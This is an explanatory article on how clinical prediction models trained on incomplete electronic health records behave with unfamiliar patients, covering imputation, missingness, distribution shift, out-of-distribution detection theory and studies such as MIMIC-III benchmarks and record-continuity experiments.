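# How medical AI trained on incomplete patient data behaves with unfamiliar patients

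## What a clinical model learns from and what its data leave out

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient has a certain disease now, or that a stroke, a relapse or death will follow. Doctors have used simple ones for decades, such as the Apgar score for newborns, which dates from 1952 and which staff can work out by hand. Newer models come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts many internal numbers, called parameters, until the program's estimates fit past cases. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and add that very few models of any kind reach routine use.

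The past cases usually come from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files that hospitals and practices keep on their patients. Staff write these files to treat patients and to bill for it, and a file usually covers only the care that one organisation gave. A partial record is one that lacks visits, measurements, periods or outcomes that existed or that somebody could have obtained. Most records are partial. A model trained on them is then used on patients who may resemble nobody in the training data. A clinician with a partial record can phone another hospital or look something up. How far a deployed model can do the same depends on the model and on what its data left out, although a common view is that it can't.

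### From record to risk score

*Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that estimates whether an adult in intensive care will die before leaving hospital. The team built it as a public benchmark for researchers, not as a product, so every step is open to inspection. The data come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at one Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012.

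The database holds over 60,000 intensive-care stays. The study excluded hospital admissions with several intensive-care stays or transfers between units, because the outcome of such an admission is hard to attribute to one stay, and it excluded patients under 18. That left 42,276 stays. The death model uses the first 48 hours of data, so the study also excluded stays shorter than 48 hours, stays of unknown length and stays without any observations in that window. Of the remaining 21,139 stays, 2,797 (13.23%) ended with the patient dying in hospital. This last filter removes half of the stays, including those of everyone who died in the unit, or recovered enough to leave it, within two days. The filter was a choice, and *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a more recent study, describes an intensive-care death model that uses the first six hours, sets no minimum stay and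 keeps the patients who die within those hours.

The model takes 17 variables: heart rate, three blood pressures, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, glucose, blood pH, height, weight, capillary refill (how fast colour returns to a pressed fingertip) and four entries from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness. The list leaves out diagnoses, drugs and age. Leaving out age matters because death rates differ widely between young and old patients. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, rebuilt the same set of patients and found that 5.6% of stays ended in death at ages 18 to 29 and 21.8% at 90 and over. The model can pick up age only through its effects on the other readings.

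Nurses and laboratories produce measurements at irregular times, but the model needs a value for each variable in each of the 48 hours. Filling the gaps with estimates is called imputation. Here, the last measurement is carried forward or, if there has been none, replaced with a "normal" value, such as a heart rate of 86, a pH of 7.4, a height of 170 cm, or a coma score of 15, meaning fully awake. Röösli and colleagues counted how often a variable was absent for the whole 48 hours. Capillary refill was absent in 98.1% of stays, height in 81% and the oxygen fraction in 70.5%. The model therefore receives an assumed height of 170 cm in about four out of five stays. Its input also includes a mask, a yes-or-no flag for each variable and hour that marks whether the value is a real measurement, so the model could treat a measured 170 and an assumed 170 differently.

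With the flags included, each hour becomes a list of 76 numbers, and a patient becomes 48 × 76 = 3,648 of them. A long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences, processes the hours in order and carries a running summary forward. After hour 48 a final layer converts the summary into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters to shrink a penalty, the cross-entropy:

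penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. For a patient who died, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3. Nothing enters this sum except the patients in the training set. A configuration that never occurs there adds nothing to the penalty, and the training procedure has no direct reason to get it right.

Turning a risk score into a decision requires a threshold. Röösli and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged only 25.5% of the Boston test patients who went on to die. Its accuracy was 89.6%, only slightly higher than the 88.4% that would come from predicting survival for everyone, since 11.56% of the test stays ended in death. People set the threshold and can lower it to catch more deaths, but doing so also produces more false alarms.

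The parameters usually don't change while the model is in use. A fixed-input model receives a set list of variables and has no way to obtain others. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial example, a warning score for patients on general wards. Several of the paper's authors work for the vendor. The developers trained the model on admissions to a Seoul hospital from 2013 to 2017, and it ran live at a hospital in Daegu in 2023 and 2024, with its scores hidden from staff. It fills gaps much as the Boston model does. The Daegu hospital assessed consciousness only in intensive care, so the researchers entered a coma score of 15 for every ward patient, which gave the model no information about any of them.

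### What goes missing

Some patients can be missing from the data entirely, because of the 48-hour rule or because researchers require complete records. *Updating mortality risk estimation in intensive care units* starts from 17,373 patients in MIMIC-III. Only 4,276 had all 19 main predictors for at least the first time slot, and 787 of them (18.4%) died. In a cohort of 16,532 that kept patients with missing values by imputing those values, 14.5% died. Very ill patients are more likely to have complete records because worried doctors order tests, so a researcher who keeps only well-documented patients unintentionally gets a sicker sample. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in *Hidden in plain sight*, a study of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, where higher means sicker, had about five times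 as many days with laboratory results as those in the first.

When patients receive care elsewhere, one site's data may lack critical events, as Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) warn in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*. Suppose a cardiologist across town diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The diagnosis code then sits in another system, and the home hospital's data show a patient without the condition, as Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) point out in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*. This gap is harder to notice than an empty blood-pressure field because the variable reads "no" instead of being blank.

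Staff never collect some variables, and they collect others only for some patients. Housing, money and access to food affect how people with diabetes fare, but *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* finds this information too sparse in a large pool of US records for analyses of the full population, and even sparser for non-White patients.

A model's data can start too late or end too early. The Boston model's input begins when a patient arrives in intensive care, so it excludes a day of decline on an ordinary ward beforehand. The MIMIC-III database contains no patients with covid-19 because its data stop in 2012. *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review of such models, notes that researchers were still building on it in 2022, although patients and treatments change constantly.

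Finally, outcomes can be missing, and then the model learns from wrong answers. Kar and colleagues linked the records of two Massachusetts hospital networks to Medicare insurance claims for patients over 65 with cardiovascular conditions. Among the four fifths of patients whose care seemed least concentrated in one network, the records held only 21.0% to 28.1% of the non-fatal outcomes (heart attacks and strokes, or major bleeding). The first network's records showed 4,906 patients with a major bleed, and adding the claims raised that number to 23,346. The records were more complete for deaths, with around 80% included. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* examined a lung-cancer database and simulated versions that missed more deaths. With only 63.4% of deaths recorded, median survival for patients on platinum chemotherapy was overestimated by 3.3 months.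 Patients whose deaths were not recorded looked like people who had stopped coming, and 74% of them had their last recorded activity within four months of dying.

An empty field can carry information, which is called informative missingness. In the Daegu data, lactate (a blood marker that doctors check when they fear poor circulation) was missing for over 80% of the patients who stayed stable and for 7% of those who deteriorated. Obstetrics and gynaecology supplied nearly two thirds of the cases, so the mix of wards may explain part of that gap, but wider evidence also suggests that test orders carry information. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that, for 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival. With so many patients, even a weak association will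 be statistically significant, so the paper's other comparison is stronger evidence. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did.

*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* argues that in this group a missing cholesterol or blood-sugar test may mean the person has dropped out of preventive care, and is weak evidence of low risk. A missing test can suggest lower risk in one population and higher risk in another, and a model trained on one will apply the same association to the other.

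Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. Values are "missing completely at random" when the gap has nothing to do with the patient. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of a technician who forgets to record a result. Values are "missing at random", a confusing name, when other recorded facts explain the gap, as when visible symptoms decide who gets a test. They are "missing not at random" when the gap depends on the unseen value itself, as when staff don't write down normal findings. Real records mix all three. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* cites a review of 46 studies of imputation in health records, which found that the least realistic case, values missing completely at random, was simulated in 63% of them.

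### Ranking, calibration and two kinds of shift

The main performance figure reported for a model is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose a model predicts risks of 0.8 and 0.3 for two patients who died, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model orders every pair correctly except 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

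Halving all five predictions would not change the AUROC, even though the risks would be quite different. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal the change. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should die. In Röösli and colleagues' test on Boston patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.861 and predicted an average risk of 10.4%, while 11.6% died. No single figure would have shown that the model ranked patients decently, slightly underestimated their average risk, and missed three quarters of the deaths at the 0.5 threshold.

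Both measures are specific to the patients on whom they are calculated. A model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its development data, and then do worse on new patients from the same hospital. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or source. Those patients' inputs, x, and outcomes, y, follow a new distribution, which can differ from the original in two important ways.

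Under covariate shift, the mix of patients, P(x), changes, but the risk for any given patient, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones die. Mortality is 10% at a hospital with equal numbers of each and 13% at one where 80% are older. A model that had learned both risks correctly would still predict the right risk for each patient. Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If a new treatment cut the older patients' risk from 15% to 9%, a model that was not retrained would still predict 15%.

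In real moves between hospitals, the type of shift is rarely so clear. Röösli and colleagues compared the Boston patients with those of Stanford's hospital in California. Asian patients made up 2.4% of the Boston group and 13.8% of the Stanford group, while people aged 70 or over made up 44% and 37%. These differences in patient mix are covariate shift. But among patients aged 70 to 89, 16.5% of stays ended in death in Boston and 11.7% at Stanford. Better treatment in later years could explain this gap, which would be concept shift. Less severe illness among the Stanford patients in that age band could also explain it, which would be covariate shift. Age tables alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

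### Patients A and B

The training distribution is the pattern of patients, values and outcomes in the data a model learned from. A patient's configuration is the full combination of their input values, including which values are missing. A patient is out-of-distribution if their configuration is absent from the training data or very rare in it, which can happen even when each value is ordinary on its own.

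In this example, two measurements are standardised so that 0 is the training average and each unit is one standard deviation. They rise and fall together in the training data, with a correlation r of 0.9. Urea and creatinine, two waste products that the kidneys clear, behave roughly like this, though the 0.9 is invented for the example. Patient A has the values (2, 2) and patient B has (2, −2). Each value is two standard deviations from average, which is somewhat unusual but wouldn't make a doctor suspect a faulty reading. When each variable is checked separately, A and B look equally unusual.

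The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised measurements x₁ and x₂ it is

d² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

For A this gives (4 − 7.2 + 4) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2.

For B it gives (4 + 7.2 + 4) / (1 − 0.81) = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80.

The distance is how far a patient lies from the centre of the training data, divided by the data's spread in that direction. Training patients vary a lot along the diagonal, where both values rise together, so A is unremarkable. They hardly vary across it, and the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of only 0.45. B's difference is 4, nearly nine times that. If the training data follow a normal distribution, about 12% of patients lie further out than A and around 4 in a billion billion lie further out than B, so no training set of realistic size would contain a neighbour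 for B.

Imputation can hide what makes a patient unusual. If nobody took B's second measurement, filling it in with the average, 0, lowers d² from 80 to 21. Filling it in with 1.8, the best guess given the first value, lowers d² to 4, so B looks as ordinary as A. The definition of a configuration therefore has to include the pattern of missing values.

### Unfamiliar, wrong, and aware of it

A large d² means that a patient is unfamiliar, but it doesn't measure the patient's risk or the quality of the model's prediction. Discussions of medical AI often confuse these, so it helps to ask separately whether the patient is unfamiliar, whether the prediction is wrong, and whether the model's output indicates either problem.

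We can judge how familiar a patient is to a model by comparing the patient's inputs with the training data, without knowing the outcome. Most clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to be able to compare the patient in front of them with the population the model was trained on.

Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the outcome, and is only loosely related to how familiar the patient is. If risk depends only on the first measurement, a model that has learned this will be right about B, even if B is unfamiliar. A patient who closely resembles many in the training data can still get a bad estimate because the decisive fact, say a bleed that another hospital treated, never reached the record. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk and the patient dies, the death does not refute the estimate, since one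 in ten such patients should die. Detecting a bad probability takes a group of similar patients, which an unfamiliar patient by definition lacks. One way around this is to test models on cases where doctors already know the answer. Pias, Afrose and colleagues do this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, where they check whether models that predict death recognise critical conditions.

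The Boston model outputs a single number, with nothing to warn a user when the grounds for a prediction are thin. A risk of 0.03 for B would look exactly like a risk of 0.03 for a routine patient, and the size of B's number depends on the type of model. A score near 0.5 isn't a reliable warning either, because it may be a well-founded estimate for a group in which half the patients die. Researchers can add a separate measure of uncertainty, and *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* tries this on the same 21,139 stays. A model with such a measure could abstain, meaning that it withholds an answer or requests more information when it lacks the grounds for a prediction. The Boston model has only a mask that flags missing values, and it would flag nothing for B, because both measurements are present.

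## What mathematics says about gaps and unfamiliar patients

Logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest prediction models, is enough to show how the risks of patients A and B can come apart. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the products into a score s, and turns the score into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a risk of 50%, a score of 4 gives 98%, and −4 gives 2%. Suppose one model has the weights (1, 1), so it adds the two measurements. Another has (2, 0), so it doubles the first measurement and ignores the second, and a third has (0, 2), so it doubles the second measurement and ignores the first. Patient A, with the values (2, 2), scores 4 in all three models, so each gives a risk of 98%. Patient B, with (2, −2), scores 0, 4 and −4, so the models give risks of 50%, 98% and 2%.

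### Models that fit equally well

The training data offer little basis for choosing between (1, 1) and (2, 0). The two scores differ by x₁ − x₂, which is small for nearly every training patient, and their correlation is 0.97, so the models rank patients in almost the same order. If (1, 1) is correct and the training set has 100 patients, (2, 0) will still fit the outcomes better about one time in five. With 1,000 patients, (2, 0) would hardly ever fit better. But if the correlation between the measurements were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the chance of error would be one in five even with 1,000 patients. A model with hundreds of inputs contains many closely related pairs.

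D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on new patients from the same source. They illustrate this with polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants are so closely correlated that researchers usually keep only one from each cluster. Using UK Biobank, a large British research database, the team built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, varying which variant represented each cluster. The scores performed about equally well on British test participants. Performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", and a score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (rank correlation 0.135). The standard rule for choosing variants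 worked slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the other group.

Developers often break such ties with a convention. Ridge regression adds a penalty for the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0), so it favours the first model, which puts B's risk near 50%. The lasso, an equally common method, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for both models, so it does not break the tie. Neither penalty contains any information about patients like B.

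A hospital can look for this problem without waiting for outcomes by asking the developer for several versions of the model, trained with different random starting points or penalties, and comparing their predictions for its own patients. If the versions disagree widely on a patient, that is a good reason to distrust all of them. Agreement is a weaker reason to trust them, because versions that all use the ridge penalty would all predict about 50% for B.

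### Filling in B's missing value

Now suppose again that nobody took B's second measurement. Regression imputation, which predicts a missing value from the recorded ones, fills in the 1.8 that made B's distance look as ordinary as A's. It changes the predictions too:

| Weights | A | B, both values known | B, second value filled in as 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| (2, 0) | 98% | 98% | 98% |
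| (0, 2) | 98% | 2% | 97% |

When both of B's values were known, the three models disagreed about B by up to 96 percentage points, so comparing retrained versions would have shown that B was a difficult patient. Once the gap has been filled, the models agree to within about one percentage point, and the comparison would no longer reveal this.

The imputed value of 1.8 is reasonable because it is the average second value among training patients whose first value is 2. For that group as a whole, 98% is close to right if the first model is correct. It is wrong for B, and the record no longer distinguishes B from the group. Multiple imputation, which draws several plausible values instead of one, doesn't help much. The draws would scatter around 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and B's true value is almost nine standard deviations below 1.8.

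Filling the gap with the overall average, 0, leaves the distance at 21, still large enough to look like a warning. Every patient with a first value of 2 and no second value would get the same distance, including all the ordinary patients who resemble A, so the warning would be a result of the missing value.

### Why the value is missing

Whether 1.8 is a fair guess depends on why the value is missing. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, give two hospital examples. Staff may record coma scores more often in intensive care than on other wards. These scores are called missing at random because the gaps depend on the patient's ward, which is in the record. Patients in severe pain may decline to rate it, and their ratings are missing not at random because the gaps depend on the missing ratings themselves.

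When values are missing at random, or completely at random, regression imputation is right on average if the regression itself is sound. When they are missing not at random, it can be wrong on average for a whole group. If staff skip B's second test mainly when they expect a low result, the imputed value of 1.8 is too high for most of the patients it is assigned to. The data alone can't show whether this is happening, because the values needed to check are missing. A hospital could find out by running the test on a random sample of patients who would not normally get it.

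A missing-value indicator is a flag, like the mask in the Boston model, that lets a model use the fact that a value is missing. In logistic regression the flag is one more input with its own weight, so it can raise or lower the predicted risk for patients who didn't have a test. Gao and colleagues compared this method with others for predicting bloodstream infections within seven days in patients with a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein. They used data on 30,862 catheter episodes at a Belgian hospital. Filling gaps with fixed values and adding flags gave an AUROC of up to 0.782. Filling them with medians or most common values gave up to 0.776, and regression imputation, usually the worst method, gave up to 0.768.

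The differences between the methods are small. The test also favored the flags, because the researchers split admissions from 2012 and 2013 at random into training and test sets, so the same staff habits shaped both. Gao and colleagues warn that a model that relies on flags could perform worse if the patterns of missing data change.

### When ordering habits change

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients get a lactate test because a doctor is worried about them, and 40 of them die. Of the 800 who don't get the test, 40 also die. A model that only uses whether a patient was tested learns a risk of 20% for tested patients and 5% for untested ones. Then the hospital adds lactate to the standard blood tests on admission. The next 1,000 patients are just as ill, but all of them are tested, so the model predicts 200 deaths, but only 80 die.

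*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced the term "missingness shift" for cases where the process that creates the gaps changes but the distribution of true values and outcomes doesn't. The paper proves that a missingness shift is a covariate shift if the model has flags for missing values and the gaps are either random or dependent only on variables that are never missing. The correct risk for a given set of recorded values and flags then stays the same.

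The lactate example has flags but fails the second condition, because the doctor's worry is not in the record. The correct risk for a tested patient falls from 20% to 8%, which is a concept shift. When the second condition holds, a flag adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other variables contain. A flag that reflects a doctor's unrecorded judgement can improve predictions, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

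Many gaps in patient records are not marked as missing data. Zhou and colleagues worked with a regional healthcare provider that had recorded 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for covid-19 as vaccinated. According to national data, the share among all adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had presumably got their vaccine elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium, so their records looked like those of unvaccinated people. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise abruptly without any change in the patients.

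In one of the paper's examples, two fields can hold the same fact. At the first hospital, staff nearly always fill in the second field and leave the first at zero, so the model puts all its weight on the second. At the next hospital, staff do the reverse, and the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone.

It can also do much worse than that. Zhou and colleagues describe an outcome that depends on two related measurements, and one choice of numbers that fits their example is

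x₂ = −3x₁ + noise, y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise

where x₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The effects of x₁ cancel, so y has a variance of only 2, which is the squared error from always predicting the average. A model trained on complete data learns the weights (3, 1). If the new hospital never records x₁ and its system enters zero, the model is left with x₂ alone. Its error becomes 3x₁ plus noise, with a mean square of 10, five times worse than predicting the average. Other numbers make the ratio as large as one likes.

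For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a correction that needs no outcomes from the new hospital. It uses how often each field is non-zero in the two places, which any hospital can count. The correction assumes that the unflagged gaps are completely random, which a hospital would have to check against an outside source such as a vaccination registry. I would be surprised if this assumption held exactly in the vaccination case, since people who use a pharmacy probably differ from those who use a hospital clinic.

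### A bound on the error at a new hospital

Patients, treatments and recording habits usually all change at once between hospitals. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a model can then do. It applies to models that give a yes-or-no answer, and the error is the share of wrong answers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

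new error ≤ old error + ½D + 4√[(2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The old error is the model's error at the hospital where it was trained. Developers normally report some version of it, and a hospital can ask for it.

D measures how different the two patient populations are, but only in ways that matter to the type of model in use. Two models of that type may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other, and D is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of models. For example, models with the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) that answer yes above 50% disagree on about 7% of patients at a hospital where the measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and on 25% at a hospital where they are unrelated. Half of D is therefore at least 0.18, even if each measurement has the same average and spread at both hospitals.

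A hospital can estimate D without knowing any outcomes. It labels each patient by the hospital they came from and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, D is near 0, and if it separates them perfectly, D is 2. Finding the best possible classifier usually takes too much computation, so in practice the result is an approximation. The hospital also needs access to the original patients' inputs, which a vendor may not share.

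The third term accounts for chance variation in the samples. Here m is the number of patients from each hospital and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. For a linear classifier with 17 inputs, v is 18. With 10,000 patients from each hospital and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.76, so the bound on the error is at least 76% even if the other terms are zero. With a million patients from each, the term falls to 0.09.

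λ is the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve across both hospitals. If the same inputs imply different outcomes in the two places, no model can do well in both and λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small when adaptation is worth trying. A hospital needs outcomes for its own patients to check this, and with those it can measure the model's error directly, without the bound.

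The comparison of patient populations is the part that is useful in practice. A large D is a reason to test the model before use, though it doesn't prove that the model will fail, since the inequality only sets an upper limit on error. The bound also concerns the average error over all patients at the new hospital, and an error on B barely changes that average.

### Why rare patients count for little

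Training has the same bias towards common patients. The penalty from the previous section is a sum over the training set, so ten patients among 1,000 contribute only ten of the 1,000 terms. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), an essay by MGH CLAI, a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, argues that this weighting systematically disadvantages people with rare conditions or unusual symptoms. The essay offers illustrations instead of measurements, but its arithmetic is easy to reproduce.

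Suppose 990 patients have a 5% risk, ten have a 60% risk, and the model's inputs can't tell them apart. The single prediction that minimises the average penalty is 5.55%, which is close for the 990 but far too low for the ten. One of the essay's proposals is to give more weight to errors on rare but severe conditions. If each of the ten counted a hundred times, the best single prediction would rise to 33%, which is more than six times too high for the 990.

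Better inputs would remove that conflict, because a flexible model could then give the ten patients their own prediction, but that prediction would be based on only ten outcomes. If their true risk were 60%, the observed share of deaths would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Giving these patients extra weight in training wouldn't reduce that error, because it adds no information about them.

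The essay also proposes reporting the gap in performance between common and rare cases. A hospital can do this for any rare group it can define, if it has enough outcomes to measure the difference.

### What models do beyond their data

With no training patients near B, the prediction depends on how that type of model extends the pattern it learned. In logistic regression, the score changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If B's values double to (4, −4), the predicted risk rises from 98% to 99.97% in the model with weights (2, 0). In the model with weights (1, 1), it stays at 50% however far B moves along that line.

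Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, avoid the runaway scores of logistic regression. A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no rules, such as whether the first value exceeds 1.5, and predicts the average outcome of the training patients in the same group. Almost no training patient has a first value above 1.5 and a second value below 0, so the tree is unlikely to form a separate group for them. B may be grouped with patients whose values are, say, 2 and 1, and get their risk. Once a value is past the tree's last cutoff, moving it further out doesn't change the prediction. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them up, so their predictions level off too. A level prediction doesn't show that a patient is unlike those in the training data.

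Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that scaling up nearly any input far enough makes such a network assign one outcome a probability close to 100%. The units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the network's scores are linear functions of the input, as in logistic regression. If all of a patient's values are multiplied by an ever larger number, the input eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From then on, the scores for the possible outcomes grow at different rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and the probability of one outcome approaches 100%.

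The proof requires that no two outcomes have scores with identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Rescaling the final probabilities doesn't fix the problem. Rejecting low-confidence cases doesn't either, because the network's confidence in these cases is high. In radial basis function networks, however, scores fade with distance from stored training cases, so the probabilities of the outcomes approach equality far from the data.

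*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to a single measurement that grows while the others stay fixed, as could happen if someone entered a creatinine value in the wrong unit. The paper also covers groups of networks and four common measures of uncertainty, including how much the networks' predictions vary. As the measurement grows, each uncertainty measure levels off. That level isn't necessarily low when the networks disagree, so the measures can sometimes still detect unfamiliar patients. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, a method that encourages the networks to differ produced fewer large areas of constant uncertainty. The theorem requires every input to affect every score in the outermost region, and it doesn't cover categories such as sex or diagnosis codes.

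A hospital can ask whether a model uses ReLU units, and someone with access to its parameters can check the slopes. Checking whether inputs can become extreme at all is more useful, because both theorems concern values that grow without limit. A simple range check would stop a creatinine value in the wrong unit, but B would pass it, since 2 and −2 are both plausible values. The theorems therefore don't determine what a ReLU network would predict for B, and underspecification is the more relevant problem.

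Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign every class equal probability on meaningless images, half of which they made by shuffling the pixels of real ones. This also lowered the networks' confidence on unrelated images. Shuffling each measurement between patients would create combinations like B's, but some of these might occur in real patients whose risk the model should estimate.

### Whether a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

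A separate detector could flag B before anyone relies on the prediction, but it must learn from familiar patients alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper. In their paper, "out-of-distribution" describes cases from a class that is absent from the training data, such as a new disease. Elsewhere in this reference, the term refers to a patient's configuration.

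Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of training patients grows. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar patients under consideration. They prove this is impossible if any combination is allowed, because the two groups can overlap. Suppose a new virus produces the same readings as ordinary pneumonia. Whether a detector should flag those readings depends on how common the virus is, and training data from before its arrival contain no information about that.

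Even when familiar and unfamiliar patients don't overlap, a detector can't always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Hospital records arguably meet this condition, since computers store rounded values. But 17 variables with ten possible values each already give 10¹⁷ combinations, and a guarantee about ever larger training sets is little help when the real one has 21,139 stays. Checking whether the two groups overlap is harder, because the hospital would need examples of unfamiliar patients it hasn't yet met.

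The paper also shows that detection can be learnable under narrower assumptions about the data, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one guarantee has to cover all cases, from a weaker non-uniform kind, and show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. The disagreement is largely about how much to require of a detector, and neither paper's results guarantee one that works for every kind of unfamiliar patient.

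The Mahalanobis distance flags B because it is based on the assumption that the training patients form a single oval cloud. If they form two clouds, their average can fall in the empty space between the clouds. A patient at that point would have a distance of 0, the most ordinary score possible, without resembling anyone in the training data. Anyone with access to those data can check for this by plotting them or counting each new patient's near neighbours.

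## Experiments that withhold part of the data

Equations can show that a gap in the data may mislead a model, but measuring how much accuracy the model loses requires data from real patients, some of them with unusually full records. Researchers can delete part of those records and retrain the model, or they can compare these patients with others whose records were already incomplete. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on whether the data lack visits, variables, outcomes or whole groups of patients.

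### Missing visits

In the United States, insurance claims can serve as the fuller record, because Medicare, the public insurer for people aged 65 and over, receives a bill for covered treatment wherever it takes place. Kar and colleagues used claims to count the outcomes missing from the records of two Massachusetts hospital networks, and also tested how such gaps affect prediction. They built models on data from 180,950 patients in one network and tested them on 103,061 patients in the other.

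The team divided patients by continuity, meaning the share of a patient's care that appears in the network's own records. Most hospitals can't measure this because they have no claims, so the researchers used a published algorithm that estimates it from signs in the record, such as routine check-ups, screening tests and repeated visits to the same doctor. The fifth of patients with the highest estimates formed the high-continuity group, and everyone else formed the low-continuity group. For each group, the team tried five types of model, kept the best one for each outcome, and checked its one-year predictions against hospital records and claims combined. In the second network, the results were:

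| Outcome within a year | Events found in hospital records, low continuity | Events found in hospital records, high continuity | AUROC, low continuity | AUROC, high continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | 28.1% | 59.9% | 0.659 | 0.802 |
| Major bleeding | 24.1% | 55.4% | 0.567 | 0.635 |
| Death | 80.5% | 88.5% | 0.743 | 0.849 |

The models built on fuller records ranked patients better for every outcome. The low-continuity model for bleeding did little better than guessing. Hospital records contained most deaths in both groups, yet the AUROC for death differed by 0.106, so missing outcomes can't fully explain the difference. Many diagnoses that the models use as inputs were probably missing too.

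The published figures appear to test each model on patients from its own group. If so, the low-continuity models were at a disadvantage both in training and in testing, because the records were incomplete in both. The patients also differed. In the second network, 9.1% of low-continuity patients died within the year, against 4.5% of high-continuity patients, although Kar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two groups had similar illnesses once claims filled the gaps in their records. A cleaner experiment would delete visits from the records of high-continuity patients and retrain the model on the rest. This would keep the patients the same, but the researchers would have to choose which visits to delete, and a random choice would not reproduce the gaps left by someone who always sees a cardiologist outside the network.

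The area under the precision-recall curve was higher for the paper's low-continuity death model (0.205) than for its high-continuity one (0.195). This measure is high when most of the patients a model flags do have the outcome, and it tends to rise with the frequency of the outcome. Recorded deaths were nearly twice as common in the low-continuity group (7.3% against 4.0%), so the difference is not evidence that the thinner records helped.

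Kar and colleagues recommend building models only on high-continuity patients. This discards four fifths of the patients, and the results don't show how such a model would perform on them, even though they would be most of the people it would be used on.

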